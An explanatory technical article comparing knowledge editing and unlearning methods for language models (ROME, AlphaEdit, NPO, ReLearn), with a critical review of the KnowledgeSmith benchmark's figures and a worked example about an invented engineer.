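# Choosing between knowledge editing and unlearning in language models

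## What editing and unlearning do, and what choosing between them involves

A large language model learns facts during training and stores them in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts go out of date, some were never true, and some concern people who do not want the model to repeat them. Retraining the model on corrected text would deal with all three problems, but it is almost always too expensive to do for a few facts. Researchers have therefore developed two cheaper methods that change a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Knowledge editing* makes the model give a specified new answer about a fact while its other answers stay the same. *Unlearning* removes certain information from the model or stops the model from giving it.

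*Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, illustrates the difference between editing and unlearning with the question of who is the British prime minister. A model whose training text ended before 2022 would answer Boris Johnson. An editor would supply the question together with the new answer, Rishi Sunak (who has since left office). Unlearning removes the old answer without specifying what the model should produce instead.

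An *update request* is an instruction to correct or remove a piece of a model's knowledge. A *selector* is a system that decides whether to meet the request by editing, unlearning, both or neither. A person can make this decision by reading the request. It is much less clear whether software could make it by reading the model's *internal representations* (also called hidden states or activations), which are the vectors of numbers the model computes between its input and its output.

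### Editing: changing one value in a store

Current language models are mostly transformers: stacks of layers that carry one vector for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each layer adds two things to that vector. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the feed-forward block as a memory of keys and values. In its simplest form (many newer models add a third, gating matrix) the block multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

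$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad v = W_{\text{out}}\,k .$$

On this reading, when the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key $k$ is a pattern of activity that identifies the subject, and the value $v$ carries what the model has stored about it, such as its being in Seattle. "Stored" is slightly misleading, because all the facts share the same numbers in $W_{\text{out}}$ instead of each having its own row. This is why changing one fact can disturb others.

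In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built an editor based on this view, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They chose a middle layer using causal tracing, a way of measuring which internal states an answer depends on. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

1. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations at the name's last token.
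2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer when put in place of the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was. No parameter has changed so far.
3. It changes the second matrix, here written $W$, so that $k_*$ now retrieves $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

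$C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys commonly occur. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, so it barely changes for a subject whose key overlaps little with the Space Needle's but may change a lot for one with a similar key.

To check for this kind of damage, Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true statement with a false one that the editing method has to write into the model. Paraphrases test whether the new answer holds under other wordings, and prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other things in Seattle, test whether the old answer survives where it is still right. They also used 10,000 records from ZsRE, an older question-answering dataset, each containing a fact, a paraphrase of it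 and an unrelated fact. They found that the unrelated fact was a poor test for damage because errors fall mostly on related subjects.

On CounterFact, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case and in 96.4% of paraphrases. The model kept the right answer for neighbouring subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning, or further training on the new statement, inserted the fact just as reliably but lowered the figure for neighbouring subjects to 40.4%. ROME edits only one fact at a time and in one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

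Anyone maintaining a model would need thousands of edits. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes many at once by trading off the error on new facts against the error on a sample of old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argued that this trade-off favours the new facts and that the damage accumulates over successive edits. AlphaEdit drops the trade-off and restricts the directions in which an edit may change the matrix. It encodes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as keys and stacks them into a matrix $K_0$. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

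$$(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and every one of those keys still retrieves its old value. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the (left) null space of $K_0$. To find it, AlphaEdit computes the much smaller matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$, keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and forms from them a projection matrix $P$, which strips from any proposed change whatever would act on the preserved keys. The edit then minimises

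$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2 .$$

Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The middle term keeps the change small.

The protection is exact only in theory. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treated those up to $10^{-2}$ as zero, and a fact whose key lies outside the directions covered by the Wikipedia sample has no guarantee. Their results are consistent with partial protection. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

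Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures and then tested larger numbers of edits. After 5,000 edits, the new answer was ahead in only 49% of cases on Llama 3, which is about chance. GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, dropped just as far but was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, and they could not establish why. On two newer models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-2, AlphaEdit never got above 50%, even at 2,000 edits, probably because their layers are built differently. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the method or the released code was the cause. They still describe the dominant approach to editing as the family of methods that began with ROME, which locate a fact's parameters and then change them.

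### Unlearning: pushing an answer down

An editing method takes a subject, a relation and a new object as input, while an unlearning method takes two sets of examples. The model should lose the content of the *forget set*, and its behavior on the *retain set* should not change. The ideal result of unlearning is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid retraining from scratch, so they approximate that model by training the existing one a little further.

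Gradient ascent is the oldest of these in common use. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling even after an answer's probability drops below one in a million, when the answer is gone for practical purposes. The training steps do not get smaller either. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called the outcome "catastrophic collapse", in which performance on everything else quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish.

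Their own method, NPO, adds a brake. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and it keeps only the worse one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The resulting training step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied, for each example, by the weight

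$$\frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} .$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1, and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to about 0.18 once an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth, so that example then has little further effect on training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this down-weighting disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

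Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on TOFU, the standard dataset for unlearning. Maini and colleagues (2024) built it by having GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 pairs in total. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, whose pairs form the forget set. *ICCU* (2026) still follows this protocol. Because no real text mentions these people, experimenters know exactly what the model learned about them, and they need little compute to make the comparison model that never saw the forget set.

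With 10% of the authors to forget, only NPO plus an ordinary training loss on the retain set largely preserved general performance while producing answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the comparison model's. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

Neither loss specifies what the model should output in place of the old answer. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds replacement answers. A second language model rewrites each question in the forget set in four ways (plain rewording, added context, noise, altered logic) and writes a deliberately vague but relevant answer to each. For example, if asked how fans can contact a person named Priya Gupta, the first model should mention ordinary electronic channels, not her email address. A further check sends any new answer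 that reveals sensitive information back for rewriting. The first model then trains on these answers by ordinary gradient descent, along with general questions and the retain set, with a penalty if its predictions on the retain set drift from the original model's.

The table gives results from Xu and colleagues for making Llama-2-7b-chat forget 10% of TOFU. Gradient ascent and NPO both included the extra loss on the retain set. Forgetting and retention scores run from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o graded the fluency of answers to forget-set questions from 1 to 5.

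| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 |

The forgetting column makes the methods in the top two rows look better than they are. An answer counts as forgotten if it contradicts the original or leaves out the key names and terms, so gibberish passes easily. The score also can't show whether the knowledge is gone from the model or has only stopped appearing in its answers.

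ReLearn, an unlearning method, trains the model to give new answers, as editing does, although the answers are vague. This makes the boundary between unlearning and editing less clear than Si and colleagues drew it. Whether a method adds new content is therefore not a reliable way to tell the two apart, and we have to distinguish them by the purpose of the change.

Gradient ascent and NPO are still commonly used, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) runs both on TOFU. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) report that gradient-based methods dominate the field. They also conclude that none of the methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

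### Three requests about one person

Suppose a language model states that Ruth Halloran, an invented harbour engineer, works for Corvin Marine and trained in Rotterdam, and it also gives her home address. Three requests arrive. The first is to update her employer, because she has left Corvin and now works for a port authority. The second is to remove her address. The third is to fix the claim that she trained in Rotterdam, which is false, but the person making the request doesn't know where she did train.

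The employer request names a replacement, which points to editing, but it leaves open whether the model should still be able to say that she used to work for Corvin. The address request names no replacement. It could mean that the model should stop giving the address in ordinary use or, much more strictly, that nobody should be able to extract it by any means. Shankar and colleagues accept suppressing only the output as a defence for copyrighted text, but for memorised personal data they call for changing the representations themselves, because an attacker can test what a model has memorised and then prompt for it. The Rotterdam request is for the model to have no answer where it now has one.

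The stored facts do not indicate whether to edit or unlearn them. The model may store Ruth Halloran's employer and home address equally strongly, in similar vectors. The reasons for treating them differently are that she changed jobs after the training data ended and that she wants her address kept private. If the selector receives the full text of the request, the model's representations of that text may well reflect this difference, but only because the request's wording supplies it. A selector that received only "Ruth Halloran, home address" would have to guess whether to edit or unlearn the fact.

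Looking inside the model could reveal things about what it currently holds that its answers do not. The model may have made up a plausible street because it never saw the address. There is then nothing to remove, and unlearning can only cause side effects, meaning changes to answers that nobody meant to alter. Late training text may already have mentioned the port authority, so that the model gives one employer or the other depending on the wording. Rotterdam might come from a mistaken web page in the training data, which could then serve as a forget set. Or the model may have put the claim together from what it holds about other engineers. Shankar and colleagues consider unlearning a poor fit for false statements put together this way, since no particular training example is responsible for them.

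The next step is to choose a method that will do the job with few side effects. ROME or AlphaEdit can use the employer request almost unchanged. A check for side effects would ask the model about Halloran's former colleagues, who still work for Corvin. The reverse question ("Who works at the port authority?") would need its own edit. Even a request well suited to editing can fail if the model is a Gemma-2 or has already been through 5,000 edits. For the address, NPO would make the stored answer less likely, while ReLearn would train the model to give a vague answer instead. Judging by the TOFU figures, ReLearn would do less harm to the rest of the model.

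The Rotterdam claim is harder to handle because an edit needs a new object and nobody has a supported one. Replacing it with Delft would just swap one unsupported claim for another. Gradient ascent or NPO can make "Rotterdam" improbable, but next-token probabilities add up to one, so the lost probability goes to other tokens, quite possibly another city. Training the model to answer "I don't know" comes closest to what the requester asked for, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also started saying they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions. If that side effect matters enough, leaving the model alone may be better.

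The three datasets offer little help with any of this. Every example in a TOFU forget set is meant to be forgotten, and every record used for editing in ZsRE or CounterFact includes its new answer. Scores on these datasets therefore measure how well a method carries out a decision the experimenters had already made. Testing a selector would require a mix of unlabeled requests of all three of Halloran's kinds.

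## KnowledgeSmith: editing and unlearning tried on the same facts

CounterFact tests editing and TOFU tests unlearning, so their scores don't show how the two methods compare on the same fact. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares them this way on 13 language models and ends with advice on when to use each method.

### One objective with two targets

Luo and colleagues begin by writing both methods as one optimisation problem. They separate the questions whose answers should change, $Q^+$, from the questions whose answers should stay the same, $Q^-$. An update to a model with parameters $\theta$ then looks for new parameters $\theta'$ that minimise

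$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta';Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}(\theta';Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta',\theta).$$

The first term, the task loss, measures how far the model's answers on $Q^+$ are from a target distribution $q_{\text{target}}$, the probabilities the updated model should give to the possible answers. The preservation loss measures how much the answers on $Q^-$ have changed. $R$ measures the size of the change to the model, for example as the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. The two $\lambda$ settings weight the second and third terms relative to the first.

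On this view, editing and unlearning differ only in $q_{\text{target}}$. In editing, the target encodes the corrected fact, while in unlearning it is a "neutral" distribution that favours no particular answer. For example, if the question is who employs Ruth Halloran, an editing target could favour the port authority, while an unlearning target would favour no particular employer.

AlphaEdit fits this objective reasonably well, although it protects old facts by restricting the direction of the change rather than by adding a penalty. Gradient ascent fits badly because its loss has no minimum, so it has no target distribution. "Neutral" also needs a definition, and Luo and colleagues give only an example, a sentence with its last word masked out. A neutral distribution could put equal probability on every token, which would produce gibberish; equal probability on every company, which would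 produce a random guess; or all the probability on "I don't know", which would produce a refusal.

Luo and colleagues define an update request as an item, such as a fact, with an optional scope that marks out the related questions. The request does not indicate whether to correct the fact or remove it. The experimenter decides that by picking the method, which also determines $q_{\text{target}}$. The objective therefore defines precisely what a selector has to decide, but it takes the decision as an input.

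### Four facts and many questions

Luo and colleagues built the benchmark by having GPT-4o draw up a knowledge graph (a network of concepts joined by relations) for each of four subjects, biology, economics, history and physics. The study changes one fact at a time, and its examples use one fact per subject. Three of the examples change a date: the discovery of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955, the signing of the Declaration of Independence from 1776 to 1777, and the publication of general relativity from 1915 to 1920. The economics example starts with the fact that the Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, and appears to replace this with a relation between wages and productivity.

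GPT-4o also sorted the graph into three levels. Root questions are broad ("What is the DNA double helix?"), intermediate questions are about a fact's role in its field, and leaf questions are specific. But the levels are not cleanly separated. The paper's overview diagram puts "When was the double helix discovered?" at the leaf level, while its list of question templates puts it at the root.

Each question comes in six forms. It can ask for the fact directly, ask for it in reverse ("Which molecule's structure was determined in 1953 as a double helix?"), or reach it through another fact, which Luo and colleagues call multi-hop. It can also put the fact in a longer passage, present it alongside a contradictory claim, or offer two candidate answers. All questions have four options. Together with paraphrases, these forms let Luo and colleagues vary the number of training samples from 1 to 10,000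 at each level. Those 10,000 samples all concern the same change, so using them is quite different from editing thousands of separate facts, as Fang and colleagues did.

The 13 models range from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters and come from six families: Llama 3, Qwen3, QwQ, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. AlphaEdit represents editing and ReLearn represents unlearning. In-domain accuracy is the share of questions on the subject of the update that a model answers correctly. Out-of-domain accuracy is the same measure on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and indicates whether the model has kept unrelated knowledge.

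Luo and colleagues put the new fact in ReLearn's retain set, which normally holds original knowledge, so training moved the model towards 1955. Their reason, which may well be right, is that in practice people more often want knowledge updated than erased. Under their own objective, however, a method that aims at a corrected fact is an editing method. The experiment therefore compares two ways of replacing a fact. AlphaEdit calculates a change to a few weight matrices, while ReLearn fine-tunes the model. The experiment doesn't test removal, and nobody checked whether a determined questioner could still get 1953 out of the ReLearn models.

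### The advice, and the accuracies behind it

Luo and colleagues recommend editing when it matters more to be certain that the fact changes, and unlearning when it matters more to keep side effects small. They find that editing is effective with few training samples and that unlearning takes less compute. They advise against relying on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, because its results were unstable. They also suggest using more data for leaf facts and less for root facts.

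In support, KnowledgeSmith reports that unlearning kept out-of-domain accuracy at 63–82% but had in-domain gains of no more than 30%. Editing reached 50–60% in-domain in economics but lowered out-of-domain accuracy. These figures cover only part of a very large set of results. The table below averages the published accuracies for 1,000 training samples over all four subjects and three levels.

| Model | In-domain, AlphaEdit | In-domain, ReLearn | Out-of-domain, AlphaEdit | Out-of-domain, ReLearn |
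|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.4% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 19.1% | 25.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 16.7% | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.5% | 20.0% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 27.4% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.7% | 13.5% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 16.7% | 13.5% | 76.7% | 77.4% |
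| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 18.8% | 13.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The table leaves out the two Mistral and two Gemma models. Their published editing and unlearning results are almost identical to two decimal places, so they can't be separate measurements of two methods.

On eight of the nine remaining models, the two methods' in-domain averages are within about five points of each other. The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, where AlphaEdit is far ahead and MMLU accuracy is the same for both methods. AlphaEdit's in-domain average on that model rose from 18.4% after one sample to 38.2% after ten, which supports the claim that editing needs little data. This is a better result for editing than the general advice implies, because the gain came with no loss of unrelated knowledge. On Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, AlphaEdit reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance and gained nothing in-domain, so a selector that followed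 the advice would misjudge both models.

All these numbers come from a small test. Nearly every in-domain score is a multiple of 4.17%, which is one question in 24. Random guessing on 24 four-option questions would average 25%, and would score between 8% and 42% (2 to 10 right) about 97% of the time. Most individual published scores are in that range. The three levels seem to share the same 24 questions, which limits how much averaging helps. After one sample of ReLearn, which barely changes a model, most models have identical scores at all three levels. Each in-domain average in the table therefore covers about 96 different questions.

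The evidence from the LoRA comparison is even weaker. On Llama 3 8B with ten samples, editing scored 25% and both LoRA and unlearning scored 16.7%, a difference of two questions. Luo and colleagues cite this as a sign that editing is efficient with little data.

If the answer key contains the new fact, a model that still confidently picks 1776 will score close to zero, so scores below 25% need not come from guessing. Under ReLearn, Llama 3 8B answered one in 24 history questions correctly at every level and sample size. Luo and colleagues infer that historical knowledge resists change more than other knowledge. But their history questions seem to concern a single fact, one of the best-known dates in the United States, and a less famous date might have been easy to change. The 70B model did reach 58% in history when AlphaEdit used intermediate-level samples.

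High scores can also be misleading. After 1,000 AlphaEdit samples at the root level, Gemma 2B scored 45.83% in biology and in history, 54.17% in economics and 58.33% in physics, while its MMLU accuracy was 22.95% in all four cases. The same MMLU figure recurs for Gemma 7B and both Mistral models, often with the same in-domain scores. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to match to two decimals by chance. The most likely explanation is that the damaged models give the same letter to every question, and that this letter is correct for about half of the in-domain questions. In all four sample questions that Luo and colleagues print, the correct option is A. If so, a damaged model can look like a successful edit. Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern, scoring 54.17% in economics after 1,000 leaf samples with MMLU accuracy at about 23%. The gains on the 70B model are more believable because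 its MMLU accuracy held up.

Two problems make the accuracies hard to interpret. The results have no row for the models before any update, so the one-sample results have to serve as the baseline. For Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU accuracy is about 44% after one sample of AlphaEdit but about 33% after one sample of ReLearn, so either one ReLearn sample did serious damage or the two arms started from different baselines. The accuracies for 10,000 samples are also the same as those for 1,000 almost everywhere, even for unlearning, where the paper's measurements of the models' internal representations differ between the two sample sizes. The claim that gains level off with more data therefore needs support from the smaller sample sizes.

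### Over-spreading and under-spreading

The study's main behavioral claim is that editing "over-spreads", changing related facts that it should have left alone, while unlearning "under-spreads", leaving intact related facts that the model should also have forgotten.

Luo and colleagues measure over-spreading with the collateral change ratio, which is the average distance between the model's predictions before and after the update, over a set of related questions. They measure under-spreading with residual retention, which is the share of those questions on which the model's answer stays the same. One of the distances they allow records only whether the answer changed. With that distance, the two measures always add up to one, so a model in which few related answers change has low over-spreading and high under-spreading by definition.

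For the experiments, they replaced both measures with simpler ones based on multi-hop accuracy, written $A$ here:

$$\text{over-spreading (editing)} = 1 - A, \qquad \text{under-spreading (unlearning)} = A.$$

If AlphaEdit and ReLearn both leave a model with $A = 0.3$ on the related questions, the edited model gets an over-spreading score of 0.7 and the unlearned model gets an under-spreading score of 0.3. The models perform identically on these questions, but the scores suggest two different faults, one more than twice as bad as the other. If $A$ were 0.8 for both, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.8, and unlearning would look like the worse method. The rule assigns over-spreading to editing and under-spreading to unlearning however the models perform. The published plots fit this account, since over-spreading runs from roughly 18% to 28% and under-spreading from roughly 72% to 82%, which are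 mirror images around 50%.

A measure of spreading also has to take the request into account, because whether a related answer should change depends on what the requester wanted. One multi-hop question in the benchmark asks for the key scientists whose discovery of DNA's structure influenced modern genetics. Editing the date of the discovery shouldn't change the answer, so a wrong answer after that edit is a side effect. But under the rule for unlearning, a right answer counts as a failure to forget, even if the request was only about the date. A right answer would be a failure if the request were to forget the whole discovery.

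Luo and colleagues found more evidence for the asymmetry when they asked the updated models open-ended questions. They used GPT-4o as a judge and sorted the errors into six types.

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Under-forgetting (the old fact remains) | 20% | 35% |
| Over-spreading (related facts change) | 35% | 15% |
| Conflict (the model supports contradictory facts) | 30% | 12% |
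| Knowledge drift (unrelated tasks get worse) | 18% | 10% |
| Worse at following complex instructions | 22% | 18% |
| More hallucination | 5% | 4% |

This is better evidence than the multi-hop scores because every row has a figure for both methods. Neither method's over-spreading and under-forgetting figures add up to 100%, so the formula above can't have produced them. The results are also plausible because AlphaEdit writes the new date directly into the weights, while ReLearn could easily fail to displace a well-known one.

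The table has some limitations. The percentages add up to 130 for editing and 94 for unlearning, so at least one editing answer must be counted in more than one category. Luo and colleagues don't give the number of answers behind the percentages or break them down by model. "Under-forgetting" here means that the old date remained after an attempt to write a new one, so the table doesn't show how often ReLearn fails when it is used to make a model forget.

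KnowledgeSmith's other tests showed little difference in side effects between editing and unlearning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, average accuracy was 76.1% after editing and 76.0% after unlearning. When a language model judged how well the updated models followed instructions, the average scores were 48.6% after editing and 49.1% after unlearning. On misleading questions that combined conflicting claims, accuracy after editing fell from 36.7% with one sample to 31.7% with 10,000, while accuracy after unlearning stayed at about 33–35%.

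The paper is also inconsistent about where over-spreading happens. According to the introduction, editing over-spreads especially at the higher levels of the graph, but according to the results section, over-spreading happens especially at the lower levels. Until this is resolved, a selector could not reliably use a fact's place in the graph to judge the risk of an edit.

### Updates in sequence, and their cost

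In an appendix, Luo and colleagues update five facts one after another in Qwen3 14B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, retesting the earlier facts after each update. The table shows the retest results for the first fact.

| Facts updated so far | First fact, editing | First fact, unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 27.2% |

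The later facts follow the same pattern. By the end of the sequence, the second edited fact had fallen from 48.0% to 46.5%, and the second unlearned fact from 45.1% to 25.2%. Each new unlearned fact also started lower than the one before it, and the fifth started at 34.2%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "inherently more disruptive than editing", although the main text recommends unlearning for its stability. Both claims could be true if ReLearn does little harm when applied once but more with each repetition. Testing that would require MMLU scores after each step, which the appendix doesn't give. A company processing a steady stream of corrections would care more about the appendix than the main results.

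When a model is supposed to forget a fact, a fall in accuracy on that fact is normally the desired result. The decline counts as damage here only if the correct answer is the replacement that ReLearn wrote. Both methods also start at about 55% on the first fact, although the single-fact averages after 1,000 samples were between 15% and 17% for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two of the three models in this test. The reason for the difference is unclear because the published sequence doesn't identify the five facts or separate the models. Five edits are also far too few to show how AlphaEdit behaves in long use, given that Suresh and Hariharan saw it fall to chance on Llama 3 after 5,000 edits.

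The figures for computing time conflict too. In the main text, unlearning takes about 0.2 hours for 1,000 samples on an Nvidia H100 processor, and editing takes about 6 hours. In the appendix, unlearning takes 1.5 hours for 10,000 samples, and editing takes roughly 6 hours. Unlearning time rises roughly in line with the amount of data, as expected from fine-tuning. Editing time stays at about 6 hours despite ten times the data, which is odd for a method that has to compute a new value for each edit. Unlearning is faster in both versions, by about thirty times in the main text and four times in the appendix.

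### Using the advice to choose a method

The advice would help somewhat with the request to update Ruth Halloran's employer, because both arms of the experiment replaced one fact with another, as that update would. The results would support using AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B, but on Llama 3.2 3B the risk to everything else would be a reason to avoid it. A selector could make this choice from the model's name and a set of test scores, without reading any internal representations.

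KnowledgeSmith offers no comparable evidence for her home address. Following the advice to choose ReLearn for its small side effects would mean training the model to give some other address, at least in the version Luo and colleagues tested. The Rotterdam request has no replacement fact for either arm to write. Even for the employer request, the selector would have to know whether the requester cares more about certainty or about side effects, and no measurement of the model can show this.

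## What the two methods change inside the model

Luo and colleagues tested the models' answers and also compared the models' activations and weights before and after each update. They concluded that editing slightly rotates a model's representations, while unlearning shrinks some of them. If that held in general, a selector might learn to use this difference. But the published figures support the claim only weakly, and studies of other unlearning methods have found a wide range of internal changes.

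### Four measures of change

The main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations. An experimenter runs the same inputs through the model before and after the update and records the activations at one layer. This gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a study of unlearning in models that handle both images and text, gives the formula as

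$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score near 1 means that inputs with similar activations before the update still have similar activations after it, and a score near 0 means that the old pattern is gone. But a score of 1 doesn't prove that nothing changed. If an update rotates every activation in the same way, so that $Y = XQ$ for a rotation matrix $Q$, CKA is still exactly 1. It is also 1 if the update doubles every activation.

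KL divergence compares two probability distributions, usually the model's predictions before ($p$) and after ($q$) the update:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If a model gave one of two answers a probability of 90% before the update and 50% after it, the divergence would be about 0.37. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Unlike CKA, it increases when all the activations rotate together or grow by the same factor.

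The Fisher score is based on how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, estimate this for each parameter $w_i$ as

$$F_{ii}\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\partial_{w_i}\log p(y\mid x;w)\big)^2\Big],$$

which is large if a small change to $w_i$ would change the predictions a lot. Luo and colleagues' score seems to measure how far such values move, since it rises with the size of the update. For biology edits to the DeepSeek model, it went from about 9.7 with one training sample to 93.7 with 1,000, while KL divergence went from about 20 to 172. A divergence of 172 is far too high for an average over single predicted tokens, so it is probably some kind of total.

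### How the scores change with more samples

The table shows Luo and colleagues' published averages. They added a small constant to each raw value, took the logarithm, and rescaled the results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A high score means a lot of change on three of the four measures, but little change on CKA.

| Measure | Method | 1 sample | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
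| CKA | Unlearning | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.692 |
| CKA | Editing | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| KL divergence | Unlearning | 0.014 | 0.392 | 0.805 | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| KL divergence | Editing | 0.140 | 0.522 | 0.606 | 0.647 | 0.652 |
| L2 distance | Unlearning | 0.013 | 0.286 | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.948 |
| L2 distance | Editing | 0.054 | 0.368 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| Fisher | Unlearning | 0.014 | 0.352 | 0.781 | 0.847 | 0.919 |
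| Fisher | Editing | 0.101 | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.641 | 0.647 |

According to Luo and colleagues, unlearning goes through a "sharp phase transition around 1000 samples", while editing changes the model gradually. In the table, however, the largest step for unlearning comes earlier, between 10 and 100 samples on all four measures, and its CKA score rises slightly between 100 and 1,000. For editing, the largest step on every measure is between 1 and 10 samples. Its KL score rises by 0.38 in that step, nearly as much as the 0.41 in unlearning's largest step, so only CKA clearly shows that editing is the smoother of the two.

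As the number of samples increases from 100 to 10,000, the CKA score for unlearning recovers while the L2 distance keeps growing. These results are compatible because the activations may keep moving away from their original positions while their arrangement relative to one another becomes more like the original.

The averages also hide sudden changes in individual results. When Luo and colleagues applied unlearning to Llama 3 with root-level biology samples, the CKA score dropped from 0.993 at 10 samples to 0.001 at 100, then rose to 0.825 at 10,000. Editing produced equally sudden drops. Between 100 and 1,000 leaf-level economics samples, the score fell from 0.986 to 0 for Qwen3 and from 0.953 to 0 for DeepSeek. Between 1 and 10 root-level biology samples, Mistral's score fell from 0.999 to 0.480. Editing looks gradual in the averages partly because its drops occur at different sample sizes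 and in only some of the results.

A more serious problem with comparing the two methods is that Luo and colleagues almost certainly scaled each one separately. In the detailed results for Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen3 and QwQ, the editing and unlearning scores each run from 0 to 1 on every measure, which would be very unlikely if both methods shared one scale. If so, a score of 0 marks only the largest change that one method made to one model family. We therefore can't use the scores at 100 samples, 0.566 for unlearning and 0.801 for editing, to judge which method changed the models more.

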